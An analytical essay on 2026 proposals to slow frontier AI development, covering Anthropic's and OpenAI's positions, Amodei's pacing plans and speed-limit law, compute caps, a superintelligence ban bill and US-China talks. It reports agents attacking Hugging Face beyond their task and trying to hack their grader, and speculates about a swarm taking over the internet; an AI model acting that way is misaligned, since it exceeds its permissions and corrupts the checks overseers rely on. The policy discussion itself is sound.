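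Competition still matters in getting China to sign. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably do not worry much about losing control of AI and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse as long as they think so. They might change their minds after incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Otherwise, they would sign only if they realised that the United States was about to reach superintelligence first.

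The second motive has a serious drawback, because the lead that would persuade China to sign also gives the United States a reason to refuse. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to either country, that losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and that a deal gives each of them 5:

| China's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Chance that the race ends in catastrophe | Value of racing to China | Value of racing to the United States | Who prefers the deal |
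|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2 | 8 | Only China |
| 60% | 0% | 6 | 4 | Only the United States |
| 20% | 40% | 1.2 | 4.8 | Both |
| 60% | 40% | 3.6 | 2.4 | Both |

In this example, if neither side fears a catastrophe, the side that expects to win refuses an equal deal. If both see a 40% chance of catastrophe, both prefer the deal no matter who is ahead. So China could want a deal even if it weren't losing, but in the scenario its motive depends on losing to the extent that its leaders remain unafraid of AI itself.

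Unequal terms could attract the country in the lead. In the third row, the United States would accept any share above 4.8 and China any share above 1.2, leaving plenty of room to bargain. Plan A uses some of that room by guaranteeing the United States more compute. But one critic whom Zvi discusses thinks China would accept equality but never a treaty that made American superiority permanent. If China insisted on at least 5, almost none of that room would remain, and a slightly less frightened American government would refuse. Zvi agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but points out that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them.

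Signing the deal would also change China's position. According to Forethought, the United States has 1.75 times as much compute as China in the scenario's 2040, but would have ten times as much if both sides destroyed their new data centres. China would therefore have a strong reason to stay in the deal and little reason to punish an American breach. If both sides raced without destroying anything, China would be much closer to winning than it was in 2029, which Davidson considers one of the plan's main dangers. A reviewer is more hopeful in *Plan A by AI 2040* that the deal would become more stable, because AI might eventually enforce promises that rival states cannot trust each other to keep.

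Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same. He suggests requiring them to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by a quarter to a half. He expects China to catch up only slightly, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. The American government would also be more believable when it proposed a deal if it had already slowed its own companies.

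## June to December 2026: companies and governments consider a slower pace

A month before the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, raised the concern that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help. It reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thought the eightfold increase overstated the gain in productivity.

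Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide, all of which Anthropic left open. Its statement therefore had the same weakness as OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a careful rival, in that each company would judge for itself whether others had met its condition.

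A company that would slow if its rivals did is in a stag hunt, and if all the leading developers felt this way, the main obstacle would be checking compliance. But a company that meant to keep racing could have said the same thing without being held to it, since nobody had yet built a way to check. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down. He saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier, and a warning about AI that builds itself can also serve as advertising.

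OpenAI had published its position on 3 June, a day before Anthropic's, so it was not a reply. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented the two as rival approaches. OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must set the rules. According to MLex (2026), OpenAI wanted a federal system that built on state safety laws, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety.

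The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic would slow down only if other companies did, and a government could order them all to slow down. Until one does, however, OpenAI's position gives no company a reason to do so. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* also called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. But it lists an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and a slowdown would most need to restrain that work.

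At the start of July, Altman proposed a US-led forum to set safety standards for AI. Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Amodei had similarly proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* to offer access to AI's benefits to attract countries to a coalition of democracies.

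### The July break-in and the September essay

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project, they wanted the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and oversight needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signers of the 2023 pause letter had wanted companies to stop immediately, whereas the employees asked only for the means to slow down. That request is easier to support from inside a company, and it would provide the checks that the 2023 letter lacked.

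In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet, using a lasting network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, since similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

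Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is one answer to the question Grace found hardest in 2022, which was whether developers who can delay only for a limited time should wait to do so until models are more advanced.

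His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

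Amodei did not want to halt training, and he thought coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead.

Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, did not. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

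Grace had guessed that convincing the ten most relevant company leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown. Several of the most important ones now said they were convinced, but by early December they had not announced a joint slowdown. This counts somewhat against her guess, though the leaders had endorsed only a general aim, with no shared limit or way to check compliance.

American antitrust law was another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so a private deal between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to build weaker models could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law that sets the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, because they wouldn't need a deal with each other. Companies can also slow down separately,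 but each then risks that the others won't.

On 29 September the White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei noted that it called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Evaluators can discover that a company is being reckless, but the accord is voluntary, so it does not oblige the company to stop.

### What Amodei proposed in November

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic had said a few weeks before that AI was now speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for concern. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it had five parts:

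- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
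- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help improve future models until a waiting period had passed.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability levels if their safety and security had not improved to match.

Amodei's position had changed considerably since the summer. In June, he wanted compulsory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and thought stricter rules might follow later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November outline also limits how quickly one generation of AI can contribute to the next.

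That limit is the most original part. AI companies have used AI for years to do small jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor, and that successor another, without any person understanding the work. Amodei considers the small jobs harmless and the chain of successors dangerous, but a law that separates them is hard to write. He proposes restricting when a new model may help with research, whatever kind of help it gives. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

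Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model on 1 March and the wait is 90 days. Its researchers can test the model straight away. If the law has the same exception as Anthropic's own version, they can also use it for safety and security work. Until 30 May, they have to use older models for research on the next generation. The wait alone doesn't stop the company from selling the new model, so customers might have it for up to three months before its developers could use it to improve its successor. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of such rules, because the public learns what a model can do before the company uses it to speed up research.

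The wait would therefore slow development without necessarily delaying a release. A ban on release alone would let the company keep using a dangerous model in its own laboratories, which Amodei's powers to block training and internal use are meant to prevent.

The wording of the wait also matters, because it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the law counted a 10% improvement as significant, a company could release a series of updates that each improved on the last by 4%. If regulators compared each update with the one before, the wait would never apply, even though five updates would add up to an improvement of about 22%. If they compared each update with the last model that completed its wait, the third would trigger the rule. annawang suggests a comparison of this second kind, in which a developer would also send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the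 model so that both could agree on which model was being tested and when the wait had begun.

Even a wait without loopholes would give researchers much less time than Amodei had hoped for. Lifland modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days that started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. They compared this with the "extra year or two" in Amodei's September essay and concluded that his proposals would not provide it.

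In their results, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1. At the second rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days, and probably more, because longer waits seem to produce less delay per day. The agency's power to lengthen the wait could therefore matter more than the initial length set by the law.

### Limits on compute and proof of safety

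Leicht sorts pacing proposals into three types: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and speed limits on progress itself. He would use all three in sequence. Amodei's outline relies on safety standards and speed limits, while the AI Futures Project puts more emphasis on limiting compute.

In August the group proposed that the US government begin with a temporary pause, which it could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could then resume some research under one of two rules. The first would allow only models at least nine months old to be used for AI research. The second would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable.

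The second rule would give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. To discourage this, the group proposes making them publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of the work and give the benefit to its competitors. The group admits that too much openness could make the safety research less useful, because companies might keep their best methods out of it.

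*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turned this into a simpler plan in November. Companies would record all the work their chips do, publish how much goes to each purpose and let an independent auditor check. In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing used to make AI more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosive stage of AI progress by a year. That is several times the estimated effect of Amodei's wait, though the two estimates are for delays to different milestones.

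A cap on AI research compute works immediately, while a deployment lag has more effect once AI does most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally use both for this reason. Customers and investors might also accept a cap more easily than a pause, since companies could earn money from the chips they stopped using for research.

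The sharper disagreement with Amodei is over his fifth principle, which lets developers continue if safety keeps up. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this kind of rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements, and companies under pressure to continue would probably get their approval. Thieves could also steal the methods for building a dangerous model from a company, even if the company had never deployed it.

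One argument for Amodei's position is that a limit tied to safety would not waste time when the danger was low. The AI Futures Project itself would ideally like a ceiling on risk, such as a limit of about 1% a month on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. Three companies that each ran that risk for a year and a half would together have about a 42% chance of causing one. How well such a ceiling protects people depends on how accurate the risk estimates are and how many months it has to last. Westover's case for using cruder limits first is persuasive while auditors cannot measure such risks.

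### A proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a much stricter approach in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) says the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

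Amodei would let a stronger model work on its successor after a wait, while Sanders and Casar would stop companies from reaching superintelligence at all. Their approach would not depend on an auditor judging a powerful model safe. Its main difficulty is deciding how broad the list of precursor traits should be. A broad list may forbid AI that people already use, which is Reason's objection, but a narrow one may let developers get very close to superintelligence before the law applies.

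Casar has since described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That would bring the bill closer to Amodei's outline, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI may contribute to AI research. Banning every use of AI in that research would affect most of the code Anthropic writes. A ban only on research done without human involvement could be easy to evade by keeping a few people nominally in charge.

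A US law would not bind companies in China, whether it imposed a ban or a delay. The US may still be ahead after a delay of a few months, but an indefinite ban would need other countries to stop as well. Unless China joined in, Congress would come under growing pressure to repeal the ban as Chinese developers caught up.

### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold regular discussions and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, officials could quickly explain that it was an accident, which could prevent a conflict. The channel might also build some trust, but it doesn't limit what either country develops.

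Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

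A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would be useful even if it were only a custom, but it would not slow the race to superintelligence. An army could honour it while companies in the same country trained models as fast as they could.

A Chinese essay published that month may matter more for the prospects of a deal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. Kokotajlo had assumed in July that China's leaders probably did not worry much about losing control of AI. The essay is evidence that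 this worry has reached the Party's leading journal, though publishing it is still far from deciding to slow down.

American proposals may still look like containment to Chinese officials. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his specific requests on China as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, slows its own companies by four months, and uses tighter controls to slow Chinese companies by four months too. The American lead is still eight months, and China had no say in the slowdown. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States was using safety to justify slowing China down.

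Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that compliance with any deal would be hard to verify. Chip controls limit how much China could gain by cheating. But they also leave China with less to lose from refusing a deal, unless the United States is willing to relax them in return for limits both sides can check.

### A managed race or a first step beyond one

The four questions separate the proposals of these six months more clearly than the word "pacing" does:

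| Proposal | Does it need one side ahead? | What sets the pace? | Whom does it bind? | What if a rival breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June statement | No | Other developers' verified restraint | Nobody yet | Anthropic would presumably resume |
| OpenAI's June proposals | Not stated | Governments, eventually through an international body | Nobody yet | Not stated |
| Altman's forum | It needs the United States to lead it | Competition, under shared standards | Countries and companies that join | They could lose access to the technology |
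| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | Left open | Nobody | Better checks would help to reveal it |
| Amodei's September plan | It aims to keep the American lead | Companies and democratic governments, then perhaps an agreement with China | At first only Anthropic | Export controls stay in place |
| White House accord | Not stated | Competition | Nobody by law | No penalty |
| Amodei's November outline | In practice, yes | A US law, within limits set by China's progress | Frontier companies under US law | A regulator can block an American company; export controls restrict China |
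| AI Futures Project's domestic rules | Yes, until China joins | A US law, within limits set by China's progress | Frontier companies under US law | The United States can speed up again |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | A US law | Developers under US law | Nothing in a US law can stop a Chinese developer |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Competition | Neither side's development | There is no limit to break |

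Amodei's November outline describes a managed race. Companies would still try to build the best model, but under common rules on testing, security and research. The American lead over China limits how much delay those rules can impose. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of about four months, which would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if China did not slow at all. A two-year delay would use up all of it. Unless China also agrees to slow down, the law can therefore make the race only somewhat slower and more careful, and American companies still have to win it.

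The outline is arguably a first step beyond a race because the law would place evaluators inside every company and give an agency the power to lengthen the wait, both of which would also be useful for an international deal. The United States could offer to raise the wait from 90 days to a year if China accepted a similar rule and let inspectors check compliance. Kokotajlo has argued that China would find an American offer more believable after the United States had restrained its own companies.

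But the law would not require the government to make such an offer, and Amodei mentions international coordination only briefly in November. Lifland takes him to mean that domestic rules could make the risk "very small". Lifland disagrees, because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years and the American lead is only months. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed.

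Anthropic itself said in its June statement that a meaningful slowdown needed developers in several countries to take part, which supports part of this criticism. The November outline is best understood as a managed race that could become something else. An American offer to wait longer in exchange for Chinese limits would be strong evidence that this change had happened.

### Objections and replies

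David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company seeks rules it can shape or that hurt its competitors, as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. Anthropic can afford large safety teams, but a newer company trying to reach the frontier might struggle to pay for the required assessments and audits.

Several features of the plan make this less likely. It exempts companies that are not close to the frontier, and a rule that delays the use of the best new models most disadvantages whichever company has them. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lotz reported that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas a company that wanted a weak federal rule would normally ask Congress to override the states. The remaining danger,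 which Westover describes, is that auditors become too close to the companies and approve unsafe models.

Another objection is that companies are policing themselves. Until Congress acts, Anthropic decides which of its models count as an advance and when its own waiting period ends. Parekh notes that the company presents its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic has begun to work with some embedded evaluators, who partly address this objection because they can tell outsiders what the company did, but they cannot stop it from changing its commitments.

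Investors could make such a change more likely, because Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may not want it to fall behind OpenAI. But on the day it announced its delay, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after falling below the $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have liked the company's caution or judged the delay too small to matter. A six-month delay while a competitor released better models would be a harder test of whether investors accept delays.

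Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of staying near the front so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that this also pushes others to go faster, and that the practices might still not be good enough for superintelligence. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that this is possible but says it works less well. If so, Anthropic could give up part of its lead without giving up its influence.

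### What had changed by December

Anthropic made the clearest changes. It put off the initial training of its next generation of models from November until January at the earliest, and said that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It stressed that no security incident had caused the delay. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said its new 14-day waiting period could also grow longer. The company's measures affect development in different ways:

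| Measure | What it holds back | Estimated effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release of new frontier models until safeguards against misuse improve | Customers' access | Little or none |
| 14-day wait | Use of the newest model to make later ones more capable | Delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it continues |
| Training run moved from November to January | One generation of models | Delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, perhaps slightly more |
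| More than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security, after dozens earlier | Human work on more capable models | Unknown |

The estimates are Lifland's. The staff transfers may matter more than their prominence in the news suggests, because they include several of the company's most senior specialists in making models more capable. The effect depends on how much of that work AI can now do without these specialists.

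Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude separate today's models from the dangerous ones, the waits would total only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

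That criticism is right that the delay is short. But the wait gives Anthropic practice in separating research that makes AI more capable from research that makes it safe, which a rule with a longer wait would also require. In its June statement, Anthropic expected to slow down only if others did, so slowing slightly on its own is also a small step further.

Its main competitors had not announced comparable delays. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed the recent leap in its Gemini models to AI helping to improve itself. By early December, Congress had not passed a speed limit or a ban, and the United States and China had not agreed to limit AI development.
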